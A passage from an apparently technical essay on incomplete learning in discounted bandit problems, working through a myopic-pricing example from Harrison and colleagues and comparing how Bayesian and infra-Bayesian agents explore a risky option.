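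Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, extended Rothschild's result to discounted bandits with many arms. The result requires discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) cites a 1981 proof by Kelly that the corresponding rule without discounting leads to complete learning. Likewise, the chance of a permanent mistake in the table shrinks towards zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

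Harrison and colleagues study a seller who looks only one sale ahead, much as the implemented infra-Bayesian agent looks only one step ahead. In one of their examples, the chance of a sale at price $p$ is either $1.4-0.9p$ or $0.8-0.3p$. At a price of 1, both formulas give a chance of one half, so the seller learns nothing from whether the customer buys. A seller who gives the second formula a probability of two thirds will charge exactly 1, because that price maximises the expected revenue from the next customer. The seller's beliefs and price then never change. The expected revenue stays at 0.5 per customer, although the best price would bring in 0.54 under the first formula and 0.53 under the second.

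Harrison and colleagues found that a small change to the policy prevents this. For two modified versions, they proved that the total loss compared with a seller who knows the true demand stays below a fixed limit, however many customers there are.

Worst-case reasoning also adds some caution at short horizons. With $\gamma=0.5$, the Bayesian in the table plays the risky machine at least once, but an infra-Bayesian agent with equal weights on G and I never does. Its first play can lose 0.5 under I, while the guaranteed gain under G from a lifetime of playing the machine is at most 0.4 in discounted reward. With $\gamma=0.9$, that guaranteed gain can be as high as 2, and both agents test the machine.
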